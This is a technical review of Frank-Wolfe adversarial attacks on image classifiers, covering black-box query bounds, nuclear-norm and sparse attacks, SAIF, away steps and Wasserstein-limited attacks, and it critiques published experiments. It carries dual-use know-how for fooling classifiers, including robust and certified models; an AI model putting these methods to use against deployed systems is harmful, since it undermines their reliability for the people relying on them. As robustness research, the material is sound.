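The convergence theorem for the black-box attack sets b = Td and μ = 1/(d√T), with a suitable fixed step size. It then bounds the expected value of the smallest Frank-Wolfe gap over T steps by

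(D/√T) · [2√(C_β L h₀) + C_β(L + G + LD)].

As in the white-box theorem, D is the diameter of the threat set, h₀ is the largest possible decrease in the loss, and C_β = (3 − β)/(1 − β). The new constant G bounds the norm of the gradient at an all-black image. (The proof treats every image in the threat set as lying within D of the black image, which is usually false. Measuring G at x₀ instead would repair this.)

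The proof needs so many directions because it handles the noise one step at a time. The variance of an estimate is proportional to d/b, and the error has to shrink like 1/√T to preserve the white-box rate, so b must grow like Td. The T steps together then need T²d pairs. Chen and colleagues call this T²d queries, although each pair takes two queries.

The ImageNet attacks used about 15,000 queries on average, or roughly 300 steps at 50 queries (25 pairs) per step. For T = 300, the theorem requires 80 million pairs per step and 24 billion in total. Measuring every pixel value separately, the naive method that random directions are supposed to replace, would give a nearly exact gradient with only 268,203 pairs per step, about 1/300 of what the theorem requires.

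The required μ, about 2 × 10⁻⁷, is also too small to use. A step of that length along a direction drawn from the unit sphere would change a typical pixel value by 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and for most pixels a change that small is lost to rounding in standard 32-bit arithmetic.

Even with all those queries, the guarantee would be trivial at T = 300. The gap is at most D times the norm of the gradient, which the proof bounds by G + LD. The theorem improves on this limit only if √T is larger than C_β. At β = 0.999, C_β is 2,001, so T must exceed 4 million. As in the white-box proof, momentum enters the bound only as a source of error, although the main reason to use it here is to reduce noise. The theorem applies to a nearly exact version of the attack that needs a very large number of queries, while the success of the version with 25 directions is an empirical result.

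### The targeted attacks

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 MNIST images and 250 ImageNet images, with a random target label for each and at most 50,000 queries per image. They used the same models and values of ε as in their white-box tests.

The black-box experiments compare Frank-Wolfe with two other attacks, NES-PGD and Bandit. NES-PGD, by Ilyas and colleagues, estimates the gradient with pairs of Gaussian samples, then takes signed PGD steps. Bandit, by a closely related team, carries information about the gradient from one step to the next and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

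| Dataset and attack | Success | Queries, all images | Queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, NES-PGD | 96.8% | 5,349 | 3,871 |
| MNIST, Bandit | 86.1% | 8,689 | 2,020 |
| MNIST, Frank-Wolfe (sphere) | 99.9% | 1,133 | 1,084 |
| MNIST, Frank-Wolfe (Gaussian) | 99.9% | 1,144 | 1,095 |
| ImageNet, NES-PGD | 88.0% | 26,303 | 23,065 |
| ImageNet, Bandit | 72.0% | 27,172 | 18,295 |
| ImageNet, Frank-Wolfe (sphere) | 97.2% | 15,424 | 14,431 |
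| ImageNet, Frank-Wolfe (Gaussian) | 98.4% | 15,099 | 14,532 |

The Frank-Wolfe attack was clearly better on both datasets. On ImageNet, the Gaussian version succeeded on 246 images and NES-PGD on 220, a difference too large to be chance. The sphere version succeeded on 243, so the choice between sphere and Gaussian directions made no clear difference. A complete attack took less than 3% of the queries needed to estimate a single gradient pixel by pixel.

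The averages over all images count each failure as 50,000 queries, which raises Bandit's average the most. Failures contribute about 80% of its MNIST average and half of its ImageNet average. Bandit was the most efficient attack on the easiest images and fell behind only on the harder ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that Bandit's assumptions about the gradient are less accurate for targeted attacks.

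### Where the advantage comes from

NES-PGD is the more useful comparison because it also used 25 directions per step, nearly the same estimator, and only the signs of the estimate. But according to the listed settings, it had no momentum, a constant step size, and a μ of 0.001 instead of 0.01. These settings changed along with the linear step, so the experiment cannot show how much the linear step contributed.

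Chen and colleagues also tuned Frank-Wolfe more extensively than NES-PGD and Bandit. For Frank-Wolfe, they searched over the step size, β, b and μ, and a full grid of the values they list has 1,800 combinations. For the other two methods, they tuned only the learning rate and took the remaining settings from the original papers. Those settings may not suit targeted attacks with this query limit.

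Momentum seems the most likely explanation. The search over β included 0.5 but selected 0.99 and 0.999, and the sign calculation shows that a single gradient estimate is of little use on ImageNet. However, no reported run used β = 0, and no one tested NES-PGD with the same momentum. The second test would be easy to run and would answer most of the question.

ZO-AdaMM, a projection-based black-box method that combines momentum with a separate step size for each coordinate, provides some indirect evidence. Chen, Liu and colleagues used it to look for one perturbation that fools Inception V3 on 100 ImageNet images. After 40,000 iterations it fooled the network on 84% of them, compared with 74% for NES-PGD, and its perturbation had a smaller squared L2 norm (38.4 versus 67.7). So an attack that still projects can beat NES-PGD by a similar margin. However, ZO-AdaMM differs from NES-PGD in more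 than its momentum, and the comparison included no Frank-Wolfe attack.

The same paper gives a reason why the linear step could matter on other threat sets. Suppose an attacker is minimizing −2x₁ − x₂ over the L1 ball of radius 1 and has reached (0.5, 0.5). A signed step raises both coordinates equally, and projection returns the point to (0.5, 0.5), so the attack is stuck. A Frank-Wolfe step would move directly toward the best point, (1, 0). This example does not explain the results above, because on the L∞ ball clipping treats each coordinate separately and signed steps cannot get stuck this way.

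### Theories that need fewer queries

Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of queries that the proofs require. Most of them study a more general problem in which the loss is an average over n terms,

f(x) = (1/n) Σ fᵢ(x).

In an attack, this describes a universal perturbation, a single δ meant to fool the model on n different images. Each query returns the loss for one image, so an attacker who samples images at random adds noise to that already caused by the random directions. An ordinary attack on one image has n = 1.

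Balasubramanian and Ghadimi (2018) proved an early result for Frank-Wolfe with estimated gradients. Their method needs on the order of dT random directions at every step, according to *An Enhanced Zeroth-Order Stochastic Frank-Wolfe Framework for Constrained Finite-Sum Optimization* (Ye, Hang and colleagues, 2025). The theorem for the Frank-Wolfe attack requires the same order. Sahu and colleagues need only one direction per step. They average the estimates as momentum does, but give each new estimate less weight as the attack proceeds, so the average covers more steps and its error tends to zero. They warn that without averaging, the noise does not shrink and the method may not converge.

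This result comes closest to explaining why a few directions per step can be enough, because its proof uses averaging to remove noise. But the number of steps it requires is still far from practical. It grows like d^(4/3)/τ⁴, where τ is the target Frank-Wolfe gap, and on ImageNet d^(4/3) alone is 17 million.

Variance reduction, a technique from the training of large models, improved the dependence on τ. The method in *Accelerated Stochastic Gradient-free and Projection-free Methods* (Huang, Tao and Chen, 2020) measures the full gradient accurately only occasionally. At the steps in between, it uses a small batch of images to estimate how much the gradient has changed since the previous step, and adds that change to the old estimate. Consecutive points are close together, so the change is small and so is the noise in measuring it. The method in *Can Stochastic Zeroth-Order Frank-Wolfe Method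 Converge Faster for Non-Convex Problems?* (Gao and Huang, 2020) needs the same order of queries. Its bound was better than the known one for a comparable method with access to real gradients, which meant that the older bound could be improved. Gao and Huang proposed a better method for that setting too.

The table gives the number of queries needed to reduce the expected gap to τ, ignoring constants. The bounds for Balasubramanian and Ghadimi and for Sahu and colleagues do not include n because they apply to the harder case where the attacker samples from an unlimited supply of images.

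| Method | Total queries | Average queries per step |
|---|---|---|
| Balasubramanian and Ghadimi | d/τ⁴ | dT |
| Sahu and colleagues | d^(4/3)/τ⁴ | constant |
| Chen and colleagues | dn/τ⁴ | dnT |
| Gao and Huang | d√n/τ² | – |
| Huang and colleagues | d√n/τ² | d√n |
| Ye and colleagues | d^(3/2)√n/τ² | √(dn) |

Sampling images saves no queries in an attack on one image. Huang and colleagues' bound is then d/τ², which is the white-box number of steps multiplied by the number of queries needed to estimate the gradient pixel by pixel at each step. This is lower than the bound for Chen and colleagues' attack, whose proof requires even more queries per step.

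Ye and colleagues avoid measuring the gradient pixel by pixel. They note that the noise in the ordinary estimate is proportional to the gradient, which is usually not zero at the best point of a threat set, so the noise persists to the end. Their method measures the slope along each random direction, subtracts the slope predicted by the current estimate, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. As the estimate improves, the differences shrink, and so does the noise.

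If the gradient stays fixed and the loss is linear, each correction with b directions multiplies the expected squared error by 1 − b/(d + b + 1). With the 28 directions that Ye and colleagues use on MNIST, the error halves every 20 corrections. With 25 directions on an ImageNet photograph, halving the error would take about 7,400 corrections, far more than the 300 steps of a typical attack. The method therefore seems better suited to long runs on small images. The bound in the table also requires the average loss to be much smoother than the loss for a single image, because otherwise the factor √n becomes n.

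### Tests on single and universal perturbations

Huang and colleagues compared their accelerated method with Chen and colleagues' attack on single images, using 1,000 perturbations for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10. They plotted the attack loss against the number of iterations, and it fell faster with the accelerated method. However, each iteration of that method measures every pixel value, which takes 1,568 queries on MNIST. Chen and colleagues' entire attack averaged 1,133 queries in their own MNIST test, so the plot does not show that the accelerated method would save an attacker any queries.

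Huang and colleagues also plotted the loss against the number of queries for universal perturbations with ε = 0.3. The versions of their method that use random directions did best, ahead of the methods of Sahu and colleagues and of Balasubramanian and Ghadimi. The versions that measure each pixel value did worse for the same number of queries, and they conclude that these versions cannot handle high-dimensional data. The theoretical results are better for accurate gradients, but crude estimates made more progress per query in the experiments.

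Ye and colleagues measured how often a universal perturbation fooled the model on 1,131 MNIST images of the digit 1 and 45,628 CIFAR-10 images from all ten classes. Their method had the highest success rate for a given number of queries on both datasets, though Huang and colleagues' method came close on MNIST. Sahu and colleagues' method improved quickly at first and then stalled, which Ye and colleagues attribute to noise in the gradient estimates. An attacker with a small query budget might therefore still prefer Sahu and colleagues' method.

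Ye and colleagues measured these success rates with L2 limits of 10 for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-10. The limits apply to changes in a transformed version of the pixels, which keeps every image valid, and not to changes in the pixel values themselves. The successes were also counted on the same images used to construct the perturbation, so the rates don't show whether it would fool the model on new images.

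These universal attacks were compared only with other Frank-Wolfe methods, so they provide no evidence about PGD.

### Square Attack

Some score-based attacks do not estimate gradients. Square Attack, the black-box member of AutoAttack, changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the loss improves, using one query per attempt. The Frank-Wolfe attack averaged 15,099 queries on ImageNet, enough for about 300 of its steps. Square Attack could test about 15,000 changes with the same number of queries.

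None of the attack experiments described above includes Square Attack, so they don't directly compare how many queries Square Attack and the Frank-Wolfe attack need. Query counts from separate papers are a poor substitute unless the model, ε, query limit and type of attack all match. Untargeted attacks, for example, are easier than the targeted attacks Chen and colleagues ran, because any wrong label counts as a success. Chen and colleagues also ran their black-box tests only on undefended classifiers, whereas AutoAttack routinely runs Square Attack on robust models.

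## Sparse and low-rank perturbations

Frank-Wolfe and PGD attacks on the L∞ ball both change almost every pixel value. Some other threat sets have simpler vertices, so a Frank-Wolfe attack with few iterations changes only a few values or produces a low-rank perturbation. Projection onto these sets also requires relatively heavy computation, so Frank-Wolfe should have a better chance of beating PGD there. The published attacks find many errors, but few experiments compare them with a well-run PGD attack on the same threat set.

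### Why short attacks have a simple structure

An attack that takes K steps from the original image returns a weighted average of at most K vertices and the zero perturbation. Each vertex of the L1 ball changes one value, so K steps change at most K values. For the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, each vertex is a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of a single row. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so K steps produce a matrix of rank at most K. If the attack treats the three colour channels as separate matrices, this limit applies to each channel. Braun and colleagues give the limit as K + 1, which allows for a starting point of rank one.

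The limit on sparsity or rank is loose unless the attack takes few steps. A CIFAR-10 channel is a 32 × 32 matrix, so after 20 steps the perturbation can have rank 20 out of a possible 32. Keeping pixels in their valid range weakens the guarantee further. At the usual L1 radius of 12, an exact linear step over the intersection of the L1 ball and the pixel range typically changes at least 24 values, so ten steps could change 240 or more. Clipping a low-rank perturbation to the pixel range can also raise its rank.

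PGD has no such limit, because each step can change every value. It can still produce sparse perturbations on the L1 ball, where projection subtracts the same amount from every entry's magnitude and sets the smallest entries to zero.

### The nuclear-norm step

Let the matrix M be the gradient for one colour channel. Its singular value decomposition is

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ⋯,

where the singular values σᵢ are in decreasing order and the vectors uᵢ and vᵢ have length 1. The linear step has to minimize ⟨M, Δ⟩ over all matrices Δ with a nuclear norm of at most ε.

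Decompose Δ in the same way, as a sum of terms sⱼaⱼbⱼᵀ, where the sⱼ are not negative and add up to at most ε. Then ⟨M, Δ⟩ is the sum of the terms sⱼ(aⱼᵀMbⱼ). For vectors of length 1, aᵀMb is never below −σ₁, so the whole sum is never below −εσ₁. The solution

Δ = −εu₁v₁ᵀ

reaches that value, so the linear step needs only the top pair of singular vectors.

If the gradient of a 2×2 image channel has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), its singular values are 3 and 1, and its top left and right singular vectors are both (1, 1)/√2. With ε = 0.5, the nuclear-norm step lowers every pixel by 0.25 and changes the linear approximation by −1.5. An L1 step with the same ε lowers one pixel by 0.5 and changes the approximation by only −1.

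Projection onto the nuclear-norm ball computes the full singular value decomposition, projects the singular values onto an L1 ball and rebuilds the matrix. For an n × m matrix, this takes on the order of nm·min(n, m) operations. The Lanczos method finds the top singular vectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by M and its transpose, and each multiplication takes nm operations. Ignoring constants, each multiplication on a 224 × 224 channel takes about 50,000 operations, while the full decomposition takes about 11 million.

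Avoiding a full singular value decomposition is the classic reason to use Frank-Wolfe. For a large network, though, the decomposition takes less arithmetic than the gradient, which requires billions of operations. The saving may still matter in practice because graphics processors handle the decomposition inefficiently. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020), who introduced the nuclear-norm attack in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, were mainly interested in the kind of perturbation it produces rather than its efficiency.

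### Nuclear-norm attacks on robust models

A rank-one perturbation changes the pixel in row i and column j by −εuᵢvⱼ, so it varies smoothly across the image if the vectors u and v vary smoothly. Kazemi and colleagues found that large perturbations of this kind look like blurring, which a person might not take for an attack. They inspected the images themselves and judged the changes invisible up to ε = 1 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 10 on ImageNet.

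Judging by the reported averages, ε applies to each colour channel separately. For one network at ε = 1, the mean nuclear norm is 0.91 and the mean L2 norm is 1.38, but a matrix's L2 norm cannot exceed its nuclear norm. The figures make sense if 0.91 is the average for one channel and 1.38 covers all three. With a radius of 1 per channel, the total L2 norm can reach √3, or about 1.73. The maximum for the L∞ ball with ε = 8/255 is 1.74, so the two threat sets allow nearly the same L2 norm.

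The table compares 20-step attacks on CIFAR-10 models adversarially trained with L∞ PGD. Each cell gives the robust accuracy and, after the semicolon, the mean L2 norm of the perturbation.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Nuclear, ε = 1 | Nuclear, ε = 3 | L∞ PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.25% | 44.28%; 1.38 | 3.06%; 3.37 | 49.95%; 1.68 |
| WideResNet | 85.1% | 43.16%; 1.36 | 2.82%; 3.24 | 52.49%; 1.68 |
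| ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 40.97%; 1.31 | 2.64%; 3.00 | 53.01%; 1.66 |

The near-total collapse at ε = 3 is mostly due to perturbations that are about twice as large. At ε = 1, however, the nuclear-norm attack fooled 6 to 12 percentage points more of the images even though its perturbations had a smaller L2 norm. These models had trained only on L∞ perturbations, and the nuclear-norm ball lets an attacker change some pixels by far more than 8/255. So the extra errors show a gap in the models' training, and PGD might find them too if it searched the same ball.

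Kazemi and colleagues ran PGD on the nuclear-norm ball, but only against undefended models. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced accuracy to 19% to 25%, while Frank-Wolfe at ε = 1 reduced it to about 3% to 4%. This is the most direct evidence favouring Frank-Wolfe on this threat set. However, the results table omits PGD's radius and step length, and a short step could explain the difference.

The follow-up by Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2021), *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method*, added a test on ImageNet with a robust ResNet-50 that had 50.02% accuracy on clean images. The nuclear-norm attack with ε = 1 reduced accuracy to 38.3% with a mean L2 perturbation norm of 1.45, while L∞ PGD at 2/255 reduced it only to 42.07% with a norm of 2.97. However, L∞ PGD is not designed to keep the L2 norm small, so PGD on an L2 ball would have been a better baseline.

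ME-Net is a defence that hides random pixels and reconstructs them on the assumption that natural images have approximately low rank. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, ResNet-18 with ME-Net kept 29.66% accuracy under the low-rank nuclear-norm attack, compared with 4.99% under L∞ PGD. This was unexpected, because ME-Net ought to remove a low-rank perturbation less effectively than PGD's noise.

Kazemi and colleagues also attacked models with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. This method can certify that no perturbation below a given L2 norm changes the label. A nuclear-norm ball lies inside the L2 ball of the same radius, so the certificate covers it too. Yet at a radius of 0.25, ResNet-18's accuracy under attack was 48.66%, below its certified accuracy of 52.26%. This is probably again because the radius applied to each channel separately,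 which allows a total L2 norm of up to 0.43. If so, some perturbations were larger than the certificate covers, and the attack did not violate the guarantee.

### Attacks on groups of pixels

An attacker can also confine the blur to part of an image. Kazemi and colleagues divide the pixels into groups, such as the regions of a segmented image, and add up the nuclear norms of the groups. Each linear step then makes a rank-one change to a single group, so K steps change at most K groups. Giving each group its own weight allows larger changes in textured regions, where people are less likely to notice them.

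As printed, the rule for choosing the group is wrong. It picks the group whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm, but the best group is the one whose gradient has the largest top singular value. Suppose one group's gradient has singular values of 3 and 0, and another's has 2 and 2. The printed rule picks the second group, because its nuclear norm is 4 rather than 3, and changes the linear approximation by −2ε. Picking the first group would change it by −3ε.

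Several other attacks use a penalty to confine the perturbation to a few groups. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) penalizes the sum of the groups' L2 norms and solves the problem with ADMM, which splits it into simpler parts and solves them in turn. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) penalizes the number of changed groups and also limits each pixel change in the L∞ norm. In *GSE*, Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2025) use accelerated gradient steps instead of Frank-Wolfe and report a further improvement in group sparsity of 50.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.4% on ImageNet for targeted attacks.

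*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi et al., 2025) compares the Frank-Wolfe attack with GSE and the paper's own method, ATOS. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on undefended models and, after the semicolon, the number of changed pixels.

| Model | Nuclear Frank-Wolfe | GSE | ATOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 78.9%; 139 | 98.6%; 29 | 100%; 15 |
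| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 65.5%; 17,663 | 98.4%; 558 | 100%; 666 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 86.1%; 16,734 | 100%; 374 | 100%; 860 |

The pixel counts are unsurprising, since a low-rank matrix can be nonzero in every entry. The lower success rates are a more serious weakness, although Heshmati and colleagues chose the settings for every attack and had an interest in the result. The nuclear norm is probably a poor choice for an attacker who wants to change few pixels.

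### SAIF

Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, use Frank-Wolfe to limit both the number of changed values and the size of each change. They write the perturbation as a product s ⊙ p, where p contains the changes, s is a mask with entries between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The attack solves

minimize f(x₀ + s ⊙ p) subject to ‖s‖₁ ≤ k and ‖p‖∞ ≤ ε.

Each iteration takes one Frank-Wolfe step for the mask s and another for the changes p. The linear step for p is the usual −ε·sign of its gradient. For s, the linear step sets the k entries with the most negative gradients to 1 and the rest to 0. If fewer than k entries have negative gradients, it sets only those entries to 1. The step size starts at 1/√(t + 1), and the attack halves it until the loss improves.

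If g is the gradient with respect to the image, the chain rule gives a gradient of pᵢgᵢ for the mask entry sᵢ and sᵢgᵢ for the change pᵢ. If both s and p started at zero, both gradients would be zero and the attack would never move. With a suitable start, the mask favours values whose current changes reduce the loss most.

The constraint limits the sum of the mask's entries, not the number of nonzero entries. If k is 2 and two equally weighted steps pick different pairs of entries, the mask is (½, ½, ½, ½), which still sums to 2 but changes four values. After T steps from an empty mask, up to kT entries could be nonzero. The published algorithm has no step that trims the mask, although Imtiaz and colleagues report success rates for perturbations with at most k changed values.

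SAIF was tested on undefended classifiers using 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each with 268,203 values. The table shows untargeted attacks that could change 1,000 values by up to 10 brightness levels.

| Attack | Success, Inception-v3 | Success, ResNet-50 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | 89.02% | 95.00% | 15 |
| GreedyFool | 40.52% | 74.65% | 1.7 |
| SparseFool | 38.92% | 69.46% | 20 |
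| PGD with L0 and L∞ limits | 11.21% | 11.64% | 1.46 |

The L0 limit caps the number of changes. SAIF also had the highest success rates in nearly all the targeted tests. With an L0 limit of 3,000 and the same magnitude limit, it reached the target label on 90.29% of images on Inception-v3, compared with 58.27% for the homotopy attack, which took 1,500 seconds per image.

Some of the baselines look too weak. The homotopy attack had a 0% success rate in every ResNet-50 test, even with settings that gave it 100% on Inception-v3. PGD reached only 14.83% on ResNet-50 when it could change 3,000 values by 10 levels. In Heshmati and colleagues' tests, a similar PGD attack fooled ResNet-152 on every image by changing an average of 1,497 pixels by about 5 levels. The models and the rules for choosing the number of pixels differ, but the contrast suggests that better tuning would have helped PGD considerably.

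SAIF's own results also make it unclear whether its masks stayed within the limit of k nonzero entries. On CIFAR-10, it reportedly fooled an undefended VGG-16 on 91.20% of images with a single changed value, compared with 10.78% for SparseFool. Allowing ten changes raised SAIF's rate only to 96.35%. The high rate for one change would be easier to explain if the masks had more than one nonzero entry.

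A test of how well the masks matched the main object in each photograph supports the same conclusion. Imtiaz and colleagues divided the number of changed pixels inside the object's bounding box by the area of the box plus the number of changed pixels outside it. The average score was 0.126. With the limit of 200 changes listed beside the results, that score would require a box covering less than 2% of the photograph, which would be unusual for ImageNet. The text gives a limit of 2,000, which would allow boxes covering up to 18%.

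Even if the masks were sparse enough, the experiments do not show how much Frank-Wolfe contributed. No baseline used projected steps on the same mask and changes, so that formulation could account for most of the improvement.

### Away steps and pairwise steps

The basic Frank-Wolfe method is slow to correct a bad choice of vertex. Each later step shrinks the vertex's weight, but a step smaller than 1 never reduces that weight to zero. If the best point lies on a face of the threat set, the iterates can also zigzag between the vertices of that face.

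Away-step and pairwise methods fix this by storing the active set, which is the list of vertices in the current average and their weights. They look for the worst active vertex a, the one with the largest inner product with the gradient. An away step moves directly away from it:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δₜ − a).

This multiplies every weight by 1 + γ and then subtracts γ from the weight of a. A pairwise step instead transfers weight from a to the vertex v that the linear step returns:

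δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(v − a).

Suppose an attack on the L1 ball with ε = 1 has reached δ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The active set contains the vertices (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the gradient is (−2, −3, 1), the linear step returns (0, 1, 0), and the worst active vertex is (0, 0, 1). The table compares three possible moves. The away and pairwise steps are as long as the weights allow.

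| Move | γ | New perturbation | Change in the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.2 | (0.48, 0.36, 0.16) | −0.28 |
| Away step | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | −0.65 |
| Pairwise step | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | −0.80 |

Only the away and pairwise steps undo the mistaken change to the last coordinate, and undoing it also makes the perturbation sparser. At each iteration, the away-step method takes either an ordinary step or an away step, whichever has the steeper predicted decrease.

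Philip Wolfe proposed away steps in 1970. Braun and colleagues explain that it took until 2015 to prove that they converge linearly for strongly convex functions on polytopes, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor over a fixed number of steps. (A function is strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.)

The proof depends on G = ⟨∇f(δ), a − v⟩, which compares the worst active vertex, a, with the best available one, v. By smoothness, a pairwise step lowers the loss by at least a multiple of G², unless the weight of a reaches zero first. By strong convexity, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most another multiple of G², so a full step removes at least a fixed fraction of this excess.

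A network's attack loss does not satisfy such an upper bound. G can be almost zero at a saddle point, at a poor local minimum, or where a confident classifier has a nearly flat loss, even though much better attacks exist. An attack can still converge quickly near a well-behaved local minimum, but a short one may never get close enough to benefit. The polytope result also does not cover the nuclear-norm ball, which has infinitely many vertices.

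### Tests with very small L1 limits

Korotkova and Katrutsa tested these ideas on three undefended models: a logistic regression for MNIST, and ResNet-56 and a vision transformer for CIFAR-10. The table shows ten-step attacks on ResNet-56 with the largest perturbation limit they used for CIFAR-10, an L1 radius of 64/255.

| Attack | Accuracy | Average number of changed values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37% | 0 |
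| PGD | 94.19% | 2,957 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 92.08% | 2.78 |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 92.13% | 2.01 |
| Frank-Wolfe with away steps | 92.10% | 2.79 |

Korotkova and Katrutsa conclude that Frank-Wolfe produces stronger attacks than PGD. It clearly did in this test, causing about 229 new errors in 10,000 images while PGD caused 18, but both effects are small. The L1 radius is only 64/255, or about 0.25, whereas the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 12, about 48 times as large. At this radius, an attack that changes one value by 64 brightness levels can't change anything else in the image.

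PGD did so little because it spread this budget across nearly the whole image, changing 2,957 values by an average of at most 0.02 brightness levels. A signed step followed by projection would have this effect, because the step changes every value by the same amount and the projection then shrinks all the changes equally. If the budget is ε and the gradient has no zero entries, this lowers the linear approximation by ε times the average size of a gradient entry, while a Frank-Wolfe step lowers it by ε times the largest.

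The earlier three-coordinate example, with g = (2, −1.2, 0.9) and ε = 0.5, shows that the problem comes from taking the sign of the gradient. A signed step with step size 1 gives (−1, 1, −1), which projects to (−1/6, 1/6, −1/6) and lowers the linear approximation by 0.68. An unsigned step with the same step size gives (−2, 1.2, −0.9), which projects to the Frank-Wolfe vertex (−0.5, 0, 0) and lowers the approximation by 1. In thousands of dimensions, the difference between the average and largest absolute gradient entries is usually much greater.

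The logistic regression results confirm that the PGD baseline was weak. This model is nearly linear, so a well-run PGD attack should do about as well as Frank-Wolfe. But with an L1 radius of 0.5, one Frank-Wolfe step reduced accuracy from 92.68% to 87.22%, while one PGD step left it at 92.64%.

The vision transformer results appear to contain a copying error. The ten-step Frank-Wolfe row lists the same four accuracies as the ResNet-56 table, from 94.0% down to 92.08%, and the same average of 2.78 changed values. The transformer's clean accuracy was 97.28%. Five Frank-Wolfe steps at the largest radius reduced it only to 97.21%, and ten steps with momentum left it at 97.22%, so the true ten-step figure is probably close to 97.2%. Korotkova and Katrutsa cite the copied numbers as evidence that Frank-Wolfe works best on this model.

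Its speed advantage is equally doubtful, since the hundredfold gap on ResNet-56 disappears on the transformer. Away steps were much slower than ordinary ones. Each image has its own active set, which makes images hard to batch, and ten steps on ResNet-56 took 3.9 seconds when run one image at a time.

Korotkova and Katrutsa's tables show no meaningful gain from away steps, although they write early in the paper that advanced variants "substantially improve performance". The perturbations changed fewer than three values on average, so an away step had little to remove. The pairwise method appears only in a picture of one successful attack, and the study gives no success rate for it.

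### A strong L1 attack based on PGD

Croce and Hein's L1-APGD is a PGD attack, tested at the usual L1 limit of ε = 12. It projects exactly onto the intersection of the L1 ball and the pixel range. Each step is signed and changes only the values with the largest gradients. At first, this is a fifth of the image's values, or about 614 on CIFAR-10. The attack then regularly resets this number to two-thirds of the number of values changed in the best perturbation so far. It also adjusts the step length between ε and ε/10.

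The table compares L1-APGD with two earlier attacks on robust CIFAR-10 models, using 100 iterations each. SLIDE is a version of PGD that changes a fixed share of the values at each step, and B&B follows the decision boundary. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Norms used in the model's training | Clean accuracy | SLIDE | B&B | L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 87.1% | 66.6% | 62.4% | 61.3% |
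| L1, L2 and L∞ | 84.6% | 53.8% | 52.1% | 50.4% |
| L2 | 89.1% | 32.3% | 35.2% | 27.1% |
| L∞ | 88.7% | 14.2% | 12.2% | 8.0% |

These results show that projection does not make PGD unsuitable for the L1 ball. Croce and Hein also argue that updates as sparse as the exact linear step make slow progress when the attack has few iterations, which is a reason to expect Frank-Wolfe to start slowly. However, L1-APGD's own updates are about that sparse by the end of the search, so a Frank-Wolfe attack might be better at refining a perturbation than at finding a good region.

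Projection gives L1-APGD another advantage. It spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε and the next 30% in one of radius 2ε, each time projecting the result into the next smaller ball. Croce and Hein reason that the worst perturbations probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the threat set, which are hard to reach from inside the set but lie in the interior of a larger ball. A Frank-Wolfe attack that always stays inside the threat set cannot search these larger balls.

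No published test shows whether these advantages matter, because Croce and Hein did not include a Frank-Wolfe attack and Korotkova and Katrutsa did not include L1-APGD. A fair comparison would run Frank-Wolfe and L1-APGD on robust models at ε = 12, using the exact linear step for Frank-Wolfe instead of clipped corners.

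## Attacks under a Wasserstein distance limit

Frank-Wolfe should compete best with PGD when projecting onto the threat set is hard, as it is under a Wasserstein distance limit. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) tested both methods under this limit, with a purpose-built routine for each. Both attacks were far stronger than an earlier version of PGD that projected inaccurately. PGD usually found slightly more errors than Frank-Wolfe, but Frank-Wolfe needed less computation per step and no step-size tuning.

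### The cost of moving pixel mass

The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as mass that can be moved between pixels. Each move counts as the amount of mass times the distance it travels. For two images with the same total brightness, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total needed to turn one into the other.

Take three pixels in a row with brightness (0.6, 0.3, 0.1):

| New image | Cheapest move | Wasserstein distance |
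|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.1 from pixel 1 to pixel 2 | 0.1 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.1 from pixel 1 to pixel 3 | 0.2 |

The two changes have the same size in every Lp norm, because each lowers one pixel's value by 0.1 and raises another's by 0.1. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the two pixels are.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) introduced this distance as a limit for attacks. It expresses the radius ε as a share of the image's total mass, so ε = 0.1 lets an attacker move 10% of the mass by one pixel or 5% by two. Shifting a whole image by one pixel moves each unit of mass only that far, even though it can change many pixel values drastically.

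In a transport plan Π, the entry Πᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Πᵢᵢ is the mass that stays at pixel i. Row i sums to the original brightness of pixel i, and column j sums to the new brightness of pixel j. If Cᵢⱼ is the distance between pixels i and j, then ⟨Π, C⟩ is the total distance moved, weighted by mass.

Just checking whether an image lies in the threat set means solving a large linear program. Wu and colleagues avoid this by searching over plans instead of images:

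minimize f(Πᵀ1) subject to Π ≥ 0, Π1 = x₀ and ⟨Π, C⟩ ≤ B.

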